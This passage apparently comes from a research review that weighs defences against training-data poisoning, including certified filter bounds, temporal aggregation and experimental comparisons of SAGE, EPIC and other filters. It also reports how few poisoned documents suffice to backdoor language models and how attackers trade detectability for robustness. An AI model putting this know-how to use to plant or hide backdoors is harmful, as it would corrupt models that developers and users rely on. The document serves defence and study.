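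The second condition is that losses are bearable. Barth and colleagues have in mind thefts of credit card numbers, which hurt a business without ending it. They concede that reactive defence is unsuitable against catastrophic attacks, because the defender has no next round in which to use what it learned. A shop can learn from an attack that makes its recommender system promote the wrong product for a week, but a maker of self-driving cars may not survive a single fatal crash.

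The effects of poisoning also persist. In the security model, each attack has a cost and rewards the attacker once. A backdoor takes one round of poisoning but may reward the attacker every time the trigger appears, until someone repairs the model. The attacker's total reward therefore depends on how quickly the defender responds. This undermines the proof, which relies on the rewards being the same for both defenders.

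A developer can easily move some of its budget, for example by reassigning checkers from uploads to purchased data. But once poison has affected the model, the developer may have to pay to train it again, and neither security model includes a charge for each correction.

Suppose a check on incoming data costs c per training run, including the value of the harmless examples it discards. Without the check, an attack succeeds with probability p per run, does harm L before anyone stops it, and costs R in tracing, retraining and testing. If the check stops the attack, it pays for itself on average when c < p(L + R). For example, suppose the check costs $3,000, the chance of a successful attack is 2% and repairs cost $50,000. If the company notices the attack after $20,000 of harm, the expected loss is $1,400 and it is cheaper to wait. If the company notices it only after $200,000 of harm, the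 expected loss is $5,000 and the check is worth buying.

The developer rarely knows p or L, and the check may not stop the attack that occurs. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), countermeasures to poisoning generally target specific attacks and protect only against known methods. Proactive defence against poisoning therefore depends on a correct guess about the attacker, the same weakness that Barth and colleagues found in proactive planning. Silent attacks weaken reactive defence, but they do not make the developer's guesses more accurate.

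### What dated records can guarantee

A defender can also prepare without guessing what the poison looks like, by limiting how much influence the data from any one period can have. Wang and Feizi (2023), in *Temporal Robustness against Data Poisoning*, observe that most defences assume a limit on the number of poisoned examples, although an attacker can often add more with little effort and would find it harder to gain more time. They give every example a birth date, the time it became available for collection, and assume that the attacker cannot set this date directly. The attacker may add or remove any number of examples, but only while the attack is under way.

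Two quantities then measure an attack, both counted in whole periods such as months:

- Earliness = (end of data collection) − (date of the first poisoned example) + 1.
- Duration = (date of the last poisoned example) − (date of the first) + 1.

If the company stops collecting in December and an attacker supplied photographs from August to October, the attack has an earliness of five months and a duration of three.

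Wang and Feizi's defence, temporal aggregation, trains a new classifier each period on the data from the last n periods. The k most recent classifiers then vote on each input. An attack with an earliness of τ can affect only the last τ classifiers, because the defender trained the others before the attack began. The answer is safe if it leads every rival by at least τ votes among the older classifiers, or by τ + 1 where a tie would go to the rival. The last τ classifiers could not overturn that lead even if they all voted for the rival. An attack of duration τ can affect at most τ + n − 1 classifiers, since each classifier uses n periods of data. These classifiers form a consecutive block, and the defender has to check every position the block could occupy.

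Suppose the company has 24 monthly classifiers, each trained on one month's photographs, and 20 of them classify a sign as "stop" while four classify it as "speed limit". Changing seven votes leaves "stop" ahead by 13 to 11, and changing eight produces a tie. An attack that began within the last seven months, or that lasted seven months or less, therefore cannot have changed the answer, however many photographs the attacker altered. If each classifier used three months of data, the duration limit would fall from seven months to five.

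The company can compute this for each sign from the votes alone, even if some of the data are already poisoned. The guarantee is only that an attack within the time limit did not change the answer, which may still be wrong for ordinary reasons.

Wang and Feizi calculated such guarantees for the task of sorting 191,939 news headlines from 2012 to 2017 into 41 categories. They mounted no attack and assumed that the data were clean. With 24 classifiers, each trained on one month of headlines, a sizeable share of the test headlines had guarantees against attacks that began up to 8–11 months earlier or lasted up to 6–9 months. Accuracy fell only slightly from an already low baseline of 54%.

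This defence discards no data, but it can reduce accuracy because each classifier trains on so little. In a comparison of single classifiers, one trained on the latest month labelled 42% of the college headlines correctly, against 57% for one trained on twelve months. For world news, accuracy fell from 59% with one month of training data to 26% with twelve, presumably because old news is a poor guide to new. A long voting history therefore suits subjects that change slowly, and short training periods suit those with plenty of examples every month.

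The guarantee also depends on accurate dates. If the company trusts the date printed on a web page, someone who can edit an old page may be able to add poison that carries an old date. Wang and Feizi allow the collector to use the date on which it first saw an example, which is safer. But all the examples in a dataset bought in one delivery then have the same date, so the collector cannot tell from the dates how long an attacker worked on the dataset.

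*Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) objects that Wang and Feizi's attacker poisons a stored dataset all at once and does not adapt as learning proceeds. The objection seems limited for a single answer, since the theorems cover every dataset an attacker could produce within the time allowed. It is stronger when the model's behaviour affects what honest users submit next. For example, a recommender system that wrongly promotes a product will soon collect genuine clicks on it, and these continue after the attacker has stopped.

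Temporal aggregation can also make reactive defence more practical. Wang and Feizi suggest that an attacker who needs many months to succeed gives detection methods more data. If the defender can also reverse successful attacks quickly, the attacker has to work for months for a short period of use. A patient attacker will still succeed eventually if the poison never arouses suspicion.

### When each approach wins

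| Condition | What the models favour | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The defender soon sees each attack and its route, and can move resources cheaply | Responding | The budget follows the attacks, and over many rounds the result approaches that of the best fixed plan |
| The defender cannot tell which weakness is cheapest to attack, and losses are small | A few defences first, then responding | Attackers reveal where further spending is worthwhile |
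| Attacks leave no sign | Preparing | A route that nobody knows about never gets any budget |
| One attack could cause unbearable harm | Preparing | There may be no later round |
| Each correction requires expensive retraining | More preparation | The defender pays again for every attack that gets through |
| The defender has reliable dates and usually finds poison within the guaranteed period | Both together | The guarantee protects the answers while the defender investigates |

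Spam filtering fits the conditions for a reactive defence unusually well. Attacks arrive daily, users see the messages that get through, each one does little damage, and the filter is easy to update. Indiscriminate poisoning of a model that the developer already retrains every week is similar.

A backdoor in a sign classifier meets almost none of these conditions, so most of the defence has to be in place before the attack. The company also cannot rely on its records of past attacks to decide what to prepare for, because they leave out the attacks it never detected. That is a reason to prefer preparations that assume little about the poison, such as limits on the influence of any one supplier or month of data, over a filter tuned to the last trigger found.

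## Theory on why filters confuse poisoned data with rare data

A general anomaly filter relies on the assumption that effective poison looks unusual, so it seems not to require a guess about the attacker. But it can keep poison that looks ordinary and discard harmless data that looks unusual. Moving the threshold reduces one of these errors and increases the other.

### What a filter can guarantee

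Steinhardt and colleagues calculated how much harm an attacker can do when every poisoned example must get past a filter. The defender starts with n clean examples. The attacker, who knows these examples and the defender's method, adds εn poisoned ones, so ε = 0.03 means three poisoned examples for every hundred clean ones. The filter keeps only examples inside a region F, and the defender trains on what remains. The loss, a number that is never negative, measures how badly a model does on an example.

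The aim is an upper limit on the trained model's average loss on new, clean inputs. The argument has four steps:

1. If the dataset is large enough, the average loss on new inputs is close to the average loss on the clean training data.
2. Adding the losses on the poisoned examples can only raise the total, so the loss on all the training data is an upper limit for the loss on the clean part.
3. The calculation treats the defender as if it trained on all the clean data, including the clean examples that the filter discarded.
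4. Training picks the model with the lowest total loss, so the total for any other model θ is at least as high. Against a fixed θ, the most harmful attack repeats the single worst example in F.

Together these steps give, for any model θ,

worst-case average loss ≲ (average loss of θ on the clean data) + ε × (largest loss of θ on any example in F).

The sign ≲ means "approximately at most", because steps 1 and 3 are approximations. Suppose a model has an average loss of 0.05 on the clean data and a loss of at most 2 on anything the filter accepts. With 3% poison, the limit is 0.05 + 0.03 × 2 = 0.11. A stricter filter shrinks F, which can lower the maximum loss of 2 and therefore the limit.

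Steinhardt and colleagues search for the θ that gives the lowest limit. Their algorithm repeatedly finds the worst example for the current model and adjusts the model to it. Together, these examples also form a real attack. When the poison cannot influence the filter and the dataset is large, the attack's effect on the training loss comes close to the limit.

They tested a filter that knows the true centre of each class on two image tasks, telling handwritten ones from sevens and dogs from fish. With 30% poison added, they certified error rates of at most 7% and 10%, and none of their attacks pushed the error above 4%. The same kind of filter gave little protection to the film-review classifier described earlier. The reviews contain almost 90,000 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to the verdict, so an attacker has many ways to place poison inside F.

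A real filter has to estimate the class centres from data that may contain poison. With 30% poison, an attack that shifted the estimated centres raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on the dogs and fish. With 5% poison or less, Steinhardt and colleagues could still certify both tasks. A defender could avoid the problem by using trusted data to set the filter, but *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018) warns that such defences are particularly vulnerable if the attacker gets clean-label poison into the trusted set.

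The bound applies only to models whose loss is convex, meaning it has no false low points where training could get stuck, so it excludes neural networks. Calculating it also requires clean data, so it is a tool for comparing designs before release. Because the bound limits the average loss, it offers little protection against a backdoor, which can leave that average almost unchanged.

Step 3 matters most for judging the harm from filtering too much. It assumes that the clean examples outside F have little effect on the model. In the paper's illustration, the thresholds are at the 70th percentile of the clean data, so the filter discards at least 30% of the harmless examples, although the calculation still includes them. The assumption may be reasonable for ones and sevens, where the defender has 13,007 training images of two simple shapes. But tightening the filter makes the assumption less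 plausible while improving the certified figure. The bound leaves out the harm from losing clean data, so it can't be used to tell when a filter has become too strict.

### When a trigger is an ordinary feature

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, question whether poisoned data has to look unusual. They pasted computer-generated hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in which hats already occur, though rarely. They left the label "cat" unchanged, so every poisoned picture was correctly labelled. A model trained on the altered collection still tended to answer "cat" when other objects wore a hat, so the hat worked as a trigger. A filter that removed the poisoned pictures should also remove a genuine photograph of a cat in a hat.

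The other examples involve no attacker. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball", whatever else the picture shows. Earlier research found that deer antlers have a similar effect on models trained on CIFAR-10. Anyone could exploit these weaknesses, but the training data contain no poisoned examples to remove.

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature without assumptions about the data or the attack. Suppose a dataset contains a hundred cats in hats, either because many owners dress up their cats or because an attacker added them. If both histories produce exactly the same dataset, any detector that uses only the dataset must give the same answer for both, so it will be wrong in one case. The two volunteers who submitted identical mislabelled photographs presented the same problem, but here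 even comparing each example with all the others does not help.

This is an argument from examples, not a formal theorem. It rules out a detector that works for every trigger and every dataset, but a detector can still work where its assumptions hold. Khaddaj and colleagues identify four assumptions behind existing defences:

| Assumption | Example of a defence | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside a trained network | Spectral and clustering filters | An attacker who knows the defence can make the groups overlap |
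| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small patch | Searches for small triggers | The trigger is a hat |
| Learning the poison does not help the model with clean examples | Filters that check whether groups of examples support each other | Clean-label poison can be consistent with the clean data |
| Every feature the model needs occurs in more examples than the attacker can alter | Votes among models trained on separate parts of the data | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

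"Rethinking Backdoor Attacks" instead assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let g(k) be a model's average performance on examples with a given feature when its training set contains k other examples with that feature. The feature's strength at k is g(k + 1) − g(k), the improvement from one more such example. A successful backdoor must be strong at some value of k, because the model does not respond to the trigger when k is zero but does once all the poison is present. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger than the attacker's, and a defender would have no reason to single out the planted trigger.

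The authors prove that, if this assumption holds and the estimates of strength are accurate enough, the poisoned examples are the exact solution to an optimisation problem. Solving it exactly is impractical, so they use an approximation. For each attack tested on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random parts of the data, then removed the highest-scoring images. This stopped all eight attacks and lowered clean accuracy by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Few developers of large models could afford so much training.

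The strength of a feature does not always distinguish poison from data the model needs. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since one more picture of the breed quickly improves a model's accuracy on it. A few pictures of a rare breed and a few pictures with a trigger can both have an unusually large effect on the model.

### Why a model needs its rare examples

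*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) explains why rare examples matter so much. It examines why accurate models fit almost all of their training data, including oddities and mistakes that look useless.

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. The class "bird", for example, includes many species, photographed close up, among leaves or in flight. A few subpopulations are common and many are rare, which gives the data a long tail. A model often cannot classify a subpopulation reliably until it has seen at least one example of it. In a long-tailed dataset of n examples, many subpopulations appear exactly once. Some of these single examples come from subpopulations that make up about 1/n of all inputs, so they are worth learning. Others come from subpopulations so rare that the model will probably never encounter them again. A single example does not show which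 kind of subpopulation it came from, so a model that ignores the useless examples will also ignore useful ones.

Suppose the street-sign company's model must read 500 rare kinds of sign, each making up one in 10,000 signs on the road, and 5,000 very rare kinds, each making up one in a million. In a clean set of 10,000 photographs, about 184 of the rare kinds and 50 of the very rare kinds will appear exactly once. If a filter discards all these photographs and the model then misreads those kinds of sign, the 184 rare kinds add 1.84 percentage points to the error rate on the road, while the 50 very rare kinds add only 0.005 points. The company could accept losing the 50, but it cannot tell them from the 184.

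Feldman turns this into a lower limit on error:

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong).

Here τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹] / E[α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹],

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E denotes an average over all of them. The factor α(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹ is proportional to the chance of appearing exactly once, so τ₁ gives more weight to subpopulations that are likely to do so. In the company's example τ₁ is about 0.79/n.

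Feldman's example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 examples, each example the model fails to fit adds at least 0.47/n to the error, and about 17% of the examples appear only once. If there are ten equally common classes, a model that guesses the labels of those examples gets nine in ten wrong, which adds 0.17 × 0.9 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to the error. The lowest achievable error here is about 15%.

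Feldman writes about training and does not discuss filters. But his theorem covers every procedure that turns a dataset into a model, and filtering followed by training is such a procedure. A discarded example does no harm if the model can work out its label from the remaining data. It does harm if the model needed that example, and Feldman measures this need as

(chance of a correct answer on the example when it is in the training data) − (chance when it is not).

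Feldman calls an example's label memorised when a model is much more likely to predict it if trained with that example than without it. Anomaly filters tend to remove such examples, because an example with few others like it is far from the rest of its class and its label is hard to predict from the other examples. Feldman and Zhang later confirmed in experiments that removing memorised examples lowers accuracy.

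The theory also identifies cases where filtering does little harm. If a mislabelled photograph shows a common kind of sign, hundreds of similar photographs give the right label, and the model loses nothing when the filter removes it. The labels of the nearest neighbours are good evidence in such cases, but the nearest neighbours of the only photograph of a rare sign show other kinds of sign, so their labels are a poor guide. Feldman finds that even single examples that might be mislabelled are worth fitting, provided that the given label is more likely to be right than any other. Ignoring them increases the model's error in proportion to the margin between the most likely label and its rivals.

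Filters can also confuse mislabelled poison with rare data. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, describes mislabelled examples as statistically indistinguishable, at training time, from useful examples of rare subpopulations. A backdoor usually uses many examples with the same trigger, so a filter is more likely to confuse it with a small natural group. For example, a hundred photographs of stickered signs and a hundred photographs of signs from one small region can each form a compact cluster with its own typical features.

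Some indirect evidence supports Feldman's account. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the model, which prevents the model from memorising individual labels. Feldman cites a comparison in which such training reduced accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits, and from 92.8% to 82.7% on the more varied house numbers in street photographs. Some of the gap may come from the random noise that private training also adds. Feldman notes that accuracy falls more for subpopulations with few examples. A filter could also reduce accuracy most for these subpopulations, and an average over all signs might hide a complete failure on one rare type.

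It is less certain how much harm filtering out rare data does in practice. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), another survey, cautions that it is unclear how far the theoretical settings used to show that memorisation is necessary apply to more typical datasets. Feldman's calculation depends on how many subpopulations have a frequency near 1/n, and on whether a model needs to see an example of each. If a model can recognise a new sign from its resemblance to familiar ones, losing the only photograph of it matters less. However, *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples also help models handle new combinations of rare features. Losing one example could then affect inputs outside its own subpopulation.

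### A few hundred documents in a large corpus

The harm to rare data would be easier to accept if most of the examples a filter removed were poison. Whether they are depends on three quantities: the poisoned share of the data p, the poison recall r and the clean removal rate f. Out of N examples, pN are poisoned and the filter removes rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless and the filter removes f(1 − p)N of them. Dividing the poisoned removals by all removals, N cancels out:

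removal precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

With the company's figures of 1%, 90% and 5%, this again gives a precision of about 15%. When poison is much rarer than 1%, precision falls almost in proportion to p.

Poison may be far rarer in the training sets of language models. Earlier research on poisoning these models usually assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which is an enormous amount of text for a large model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough. The researchers came from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities.

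The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. They trained every size on about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each dataset and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

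The backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack counted as a success if the trigger increased perplexity, a score for how improbable a text is, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. The largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

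Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German. It also held when they fine-tuned finished models to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. In the fine-tuning experiments, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

Souly and colleagues tested only simple behaviours and do not know whether more complex ones would need more poison. The largest model they trained from scratch had 13 billion parameters. Further training on clean data weakened the language-switching backdoor. They report that their pretraining backdoors did not survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, though they tested this only on smaller models and with a simplified procedure. The study therefore shows how little poison can plant a backdoor during the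 main phase of training, but not that the backdoor would still work in a released product.

An illustrative corpus of 200 million documents is about the size of the largest experiment if the average document has 1,300 tokens. If 250 of the documents are poisoned, p is 1.25 in a million. A filter that removes 95% of the poisoned documents and only 1% of the harmless ones would discard about 238 poisoned documents and 2 million harmless ones. Its precision would be about 0.012%, or one poisoned document in every 8,400 removed, and about 12 poisoned documents would remain.

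For a precision of one half, f must equal pr/(1 − p), or about 1.2 in a million. The filter could then wrongly flag only about 238 of 200 million harmless documents. The table shows intermediate cases, with recall held at 95%.

| Clean removal rate | Harmless documents removed | Removal precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2,000,000 | 0.012% |
| 0.1% | 200,000 | 0.12% |
| 0.01% | 20,000 | 1.2% |
| 0.001% | 2,000 | 11% |
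| 0.00012% | 238 | 50% |

Souly and colleagues note that searching for anomalies may produce false positives, because anomalies are common in real data. Web text includes tables, computer code, rare languages and badly scanned books. Human review would not easily solve the problem at the highest of these rates. At one minute per document, one reviewer would need more than 16 working years of 2,000 hours each to check 2 million documents.

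The filter might well stop the attack despite its poor precision. If 100 poisoned documents were too few in the experiments, 12 should be too few as well. A recall of 60% would already reduce 250 documents to 100, so a defender facing this exact attack could use a looser threshold and keep more harmless text. An attacker who expects a recall of 95% could plant 5,000 documents, still only one in 40,000, so that 250 would get through.

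Losing 2 million documents may do more harm than their small share of the corpus suggests, because the filter does not choose them at random. In Feldman's Zipf example, removing a random 1% of the data removes few single examples and adds roughly 0.08 percentage points to the error. If the removed 1% consists entirely of single examples that the model then gets wrong, the error rises by 0.47 points, about six times as much. These figures are for classification and may not hold for language models, but they show why two filters with the same clean removal rate can do different amounts of harm.

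### The attacker's trade-off

An attacker who plants more poison to get past a filter also takes a greater risk of discovery. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) argues that researchers overestimate poisoning attacks by testing separately whether an attack is hard to detect and whether it is robust, meaning that it survives attempts to repair the model. In its experiments with backdoors in image classifiers, injecting many poisoned images made the backdoor robust but easier to detect, which the paper calls over-poisoning. Injecting few, or under-poisoning, made the backdoor hard to detect but easy to remove, so a successful attacker has to avoid both.

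Their defences work on the trained model and discard no training data, but they need a small set of trusted images. The repair method changes how the model represents images internally while preserving its answers on the trusted set. Because no trusted image contains the trigger, the repair does not preserve the model's response to it. The detection method then searches for a pattern that fools the original model but not the repaired one. With trusted sets equal to 1% of the training data for CIFAR-10 and 2.5% for ImageNet, the defences mitigated every poisoning attack tested and lowered accuracy by at most 2%.

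This partly answers the pessimism about filters, because a defender who cannot identify each poisoned example may still notice or remove a backdoor that is strong enough to be useful to the attacker. If repair follows filtering, the filter could use a looser threshold that keeps most of the rare data and removes only enough poison to leave a weak backdoor, which the repair could then eliminate. Lukas and Kerschbaum did not test this combination on text, where results from Souly and colleagues suggest that a tiny share of the corpus can be enough for an effective attack. Lukas and Kerschbaum also find that attacks on larger models are easier to detect but more robust, so neither side clearly benefits from scale. An attacker who controls the training can largely escape the trade-off.

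Adding more poison does not always make it easier to find. In one test by Khaddaj and colleagues, 5% of the images were poisoned, and their measure of feature strength did little better than chance at separating poisoned from clean images. They had estimated strength by training models on random halves of the data. Half of the poison was already enough to make the backdoor fully effective, so one more poisoned image made no difference and the trigger appeared to have no strength. When they trained on random samples of 30% instead, the measure separated the two groups almost perfectly. They could find and correct the fault because they had planted the poison themselves, but a developer facing an unknown attack would have only the scores.

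## Experiments that plant poison and count what filters remove

The theory explains why filters discard rare data along with poison, but it cannot predict how much a particular filter will discard. Researchers measure that by planting poison and counting what the filter removes. They then train one model on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data, and compare how often attacks succeed and how accurate each model is on clean inputs.

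The share of poison a filter finds does not reliably predict whether the attack will work on the trained model. An attack can fail even when the filter misses most of the poison, and it can remain intact after the filter finds nine-tenths of it.

### An early count close to chance

*Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) presents gradient matching, a clean-label attack that makes a model misclassify one chosen image, and includes an early count of what a filter removes. The researchers poisoned 2,000 of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, all from a single class of 5,000, or 40% of that class. An anomaly filter then removed 10% of the class, or 500 images. On average over six runs, 248 of these were poisoned and 252 were harmless, whereas removing 500 at random would have taken out about 200 poisoned and 300 harmless images. When the filter removed 20% of the class, it took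 out 467 poisoned and 533 harmless images, compared with 400 and 600 by chance.

Removal precision means little without the poisoned share of the data. This filter's precision of about 50% was only about 1.2 times better than chance. The street-sign company's filter had a precision of 15%, which was 15 times better than chance because only 1% of the company's photographs were poisoned. At the 10% setting, this filter also left 1,752 poisoned images in place. Geiping and colleagues found that the poisoned images were distributed around the class centre much like the clean ones, which made them hard for the filter to distinguish.

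### Five defences against one attack

*SAGE* tests several defences against the same attack with less poison, 500 of the 50,000 images. Its own filter competes with four others:

- Deep k-NN, the nearest-neighbour filter by Peri and colleagues;
- EPIC, which drops isolated examples while the model is training;
- Meta-Sift, which normally picks out a small set of clean images, but which here discards the 1,000 images it ranks lowest;
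- confusion training, the method by Qi and colleagues.

The SAGE filter starts from 22 images whose status somebody has checked: two clean images from each of the ten classes, and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate collection turns every image into a list of numbers. Each image in the suspect data then gets the score

(total weight of the known poisoned images) / (total weight of all 22 known images).

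A known image's weight rises steeply with its similarity to the image being scored. The weight is exp(τ × similarity), where the constant τ sets how steeply it rises. The filter removes every image that scores 0.5 or more, which requires the image to resemble the two poisoned examples so closely that they weigh at least as much as the twenty clean ones combined. An image equally similar to all 22 known images would score 2/22, or 0.09.

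This defence is reactive because someone must already have found two poisoned images, which gives it information the other filters lack. Such images may be hard to find. *SAGE* cites a test in which 48 professional annotators missed more than 86% of the poisoned images that had subtle alterations and correct labels.

The table gives averages over 20 poisoned datasets. The last two count-based columns, clean removal rate and precision, follow from the published counts.

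| Defence | Images removed | Poisoned images among them | Clean removal rate | Removal precision | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0% | – | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 897 | 480 | 0.8% | 54% | 5% | 89.9% |
| EPIC | 20,174 | 60 | 41% | 0.3% | 5% | 87.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 225 | 39 | 0.4% | 17% | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 1,000 | 51 | 1.9% | 5% | 40% | 89.5% |
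| Confusion training | Not reported | Not reported | – | – | 15% | 90.5% |

Attacks succeeded at the same rate against SAGE and EPIC, but EPIC removed 22 times as many images. Reporting only attack success would make the two look equally good. Small differences in attack success deserve little weight because each dataset counts as one success or one failure, so the gap between 5% and 10% is a single dataset.

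The SAGE filter's low clean removal rate depends on which clean images somebody has checked. In a separate test, the filter removed roughly 200 harmless images when the checked set had the same number from every class, and 1,500 to 2,200 when the set was drawn at random. In the main results, it removed 272 to 505 with balanced sets. Twenty images drawn at random will usually miss at least one of ten classes, and harmless images from a missing class then have no clean example to resemble. Rare kinds of images within a class could have the same problem, but the experiment did not test this.

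### Why finding a few poisoned images can be enough

The attack almost always failed against EPIC, which looks odd because EPIC removed 40% of the dataset but only 12% of the poison. Removing 40% at random would have caught about 200 poisoned images instead of 60.

In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, the paper that introduced EPIC, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) tried different combinations of poisoned images to find the smallest set that still made an attack succeed. For gradient matching against a model trained from scratch, that set contained only about 8% of the poison. A small alteration can rarely change an image enough to help the attack, so most of the poisoned images contribute nothing. The attacker's task is easier when a developer retrains only the last layer of an existing network, and in that setting about 90% of the poison was effective.

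Eight per cent of 500 is 40, so a filter that finds 60 poisoned images may have found nearly all those that matter. The counts in *SAGE* are consistent with this. EPIC found 57 to 60 poisoned images when the model was trained from scratch, but 374 to 481 when the model built on an existing network. Deep k-NN may also have removed the images that mattered most, since it cut attack success from 95% to 10% by removing just 39 poisoned images. Poison recall is a poor guide to these results because it counts every poisoned example equally, however dangerous each one is.

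EPIC filters examples during training, after an initial period of ordinary training. It compares examples by their gradients, meaning the change each example would make to the model. In each class, it chooses a set of representatives that together lie as close as possible to all the other examples, then assigns each example to its nearest representative. It drops any representative that is isolated, meaning that no other example is assigned to it. EPIC repeats this procedure every few passes through the data.

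Yang and colleagues write that EPIC drops only a small number of clean examples. They support this with charts but no table of removals, and the claim is hard to reconcile with the 20,000 images counted in the later paper. The choice of setting may explain part of the gap. In their own tests, with representatives equal to 10% of the data, EPIC reduced attack success from 45% to 2.3% and accuracy from 95.0% to 92.5%. With 20% and 30%, attack success fell slightly further, but accuracy dropped to 89.7% and 87.1%. The 87.9% in the table above lies between the results for these two stricter settings, and *SAGE* does not state which setting it used. Yang and colleagues also note that training on fewer examples usually saves enough time to offset the time EPIC takes, which would be unlikely if EPIC dropped only a few.

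The two papers contradict each other on one test. Both use Tiny ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small photographs in 200 classes, and an attack called Bullseye Polytope. Yang and colleagues report that EPIC reduced attack success from 40% to 0%, while accuracy fell from 61.8% to 57.5%. In *SAGE*, EPIC removed 40,036 images, including 87 of the 250 poisoned ones, but attack success stayed at 30%, the same as without a defence. Accuracy fell from 61.5% to 55.7%. Chance may explain some of the difference, since one test used only ten poisoned datasets and the other 20, but a developer could not tell from the two papers whether EPIC works on such data.

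EPIC also comes with a theorem about ordinary performance. Let ρ be the largest change in the overall gradient that dropping examples causes, G the largest size of the gradient, η the size of each training step and μ a constant that describes how steeply the loss falls. Under the paper's assumptions, after t steps

loss ≤ (1 − ημ)ᵗ × (starting loss) + (2ρG − ρ²)/(2μ).

The first term shrinks during training, while the second remains but is small if dropping examples hardly changes the overall gradient. Yang and colleagues show that the examples EPIC keeps preserve this gradient better than a random subset of the same size.

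The overall gradient is a sum over all examples, and an isolated example contributes very little to it, so ρ can stay small even when the filter drops the only photograph of a rare street sign. The theorem limits the average loss but not the loss on rare kinds of input. The bound by Steinhardt and colleagues has the same weakness.

### Accuracy that fell for another reason

In the comparison above, Deep k-NN removed only 225 images, less than half a per cent of the data, yet accuracy fell from 94.9% to 90.1%. EPIC removed about 90 times as many images, but accuracy was only two points lower than with Deep k-NN.

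Deep k-NN discarded 186 harmless images, but losing them cannot plausibly explain a drop of nearly five points. Even if the model had needed all of them, the loss would have been only about 0.2 points at the rate in Feldman's Zipf example, 0.47/n per image.

The same filter, Deep k-NN, reduced accuracy much less in an earlier test. Yang and colleagues ran it against a weaker version of gradient matching, in which the attacker may change each pixel by half as much, and accuracy fell by 0.6 points, from 92.5% to 91.9%. In *SAGE*, against an attack with the same pixel limit, accuracy fell by 5.1 points after the filter removed 205 images. Attack success fell from 25% to 21% in the earlier test and from 75% to 10% in *SAGE*. Models trained for 40 passes through the data in the earlier test and 200 in *SAGE*, but longer training does not obviously explain why the loss of accuracy was eight times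 as large.

All five defences in the table lowered accuracy by between 4.4 and 6.9 points, so the losses probably have a common cause. One possibility is that the filtered models were trained with a different procedure from the unfiltered one. The paper's backdoor tests lend this some support, because they used a single fixed training recipe and the SAGE filter lowered accuracy by at most half a point on three of four attacks. Accuracy also hardly changed in the tests that adapted an existing network, even though EPIC removed more than 9,000 images.

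The researchers could test whether Deep k-NN's choice of images caused the drop in accuracy by removing 225 images at random and training on the rest with exactly the procedure they used after Deep k-NN. If accuracy again fell to about 90%, that choice would not be the cause. Without this control, a reader can compare the filters with each other, provided they shared a training procedure, but cannot estimate how much over-filtering reduces accuracy by comparing them with the undefended model.

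### Low attack success from a damaged model

The backdoor tests in *SAGE* cover four clean-label attacks, each with 500 poisoned images. One of the defences, FLARE, combines the activity of all layers in a trained network, splits the dataset into two clusters and treats the more stable cluster as poison. Each cell below gives the attack success rate followed by clean accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

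| Attack | No defence | SAGE | Confusion training | FLARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus | 91% / 95% | 13% / 93% | 10% / 91% | 5% / 54% |
| Wicked-BadNets | 90% / 95% | 27% / 95% | 81% / 95% | 7% / 55% |
| Wicked-Blended | 94% / 95% | 46% / 95% | 57% / 94% | 10% / 46% |
| Wicked-SIG | 94% / 95% | 34% / 94% | 76% / 95% | 7% / 49% |

FLARE has the lowest attack success rate on every attack except Narcissus, where another filter does slightly better. But models trained on the data it keeps misclassify about half of all ordinary images. A model that guessed at random among ten classes would choose the attacker's class 10% of the time, so an attack success rate of 5–10% does not show that FLARE found the poison. *SAGE* attributes the low accuracy to the amount of data FLARE discarded. This is a reasonable inference, since FLARE can discard a whole cluster, but the paper does not report how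 much data it removed.

Confusion training did far worse here than in the tests by Qi and colleagues. The three "Wicked" attacks, in which the attacker chooses which images to poison for the greatest effect, still succeeded 57–81% of the time after confusion training. Bullseye Polytope, which has no trigger, still succeeded 25–70% of the time. Its success is unsurprising, because confusion training looks for a link between a trigger and a class.

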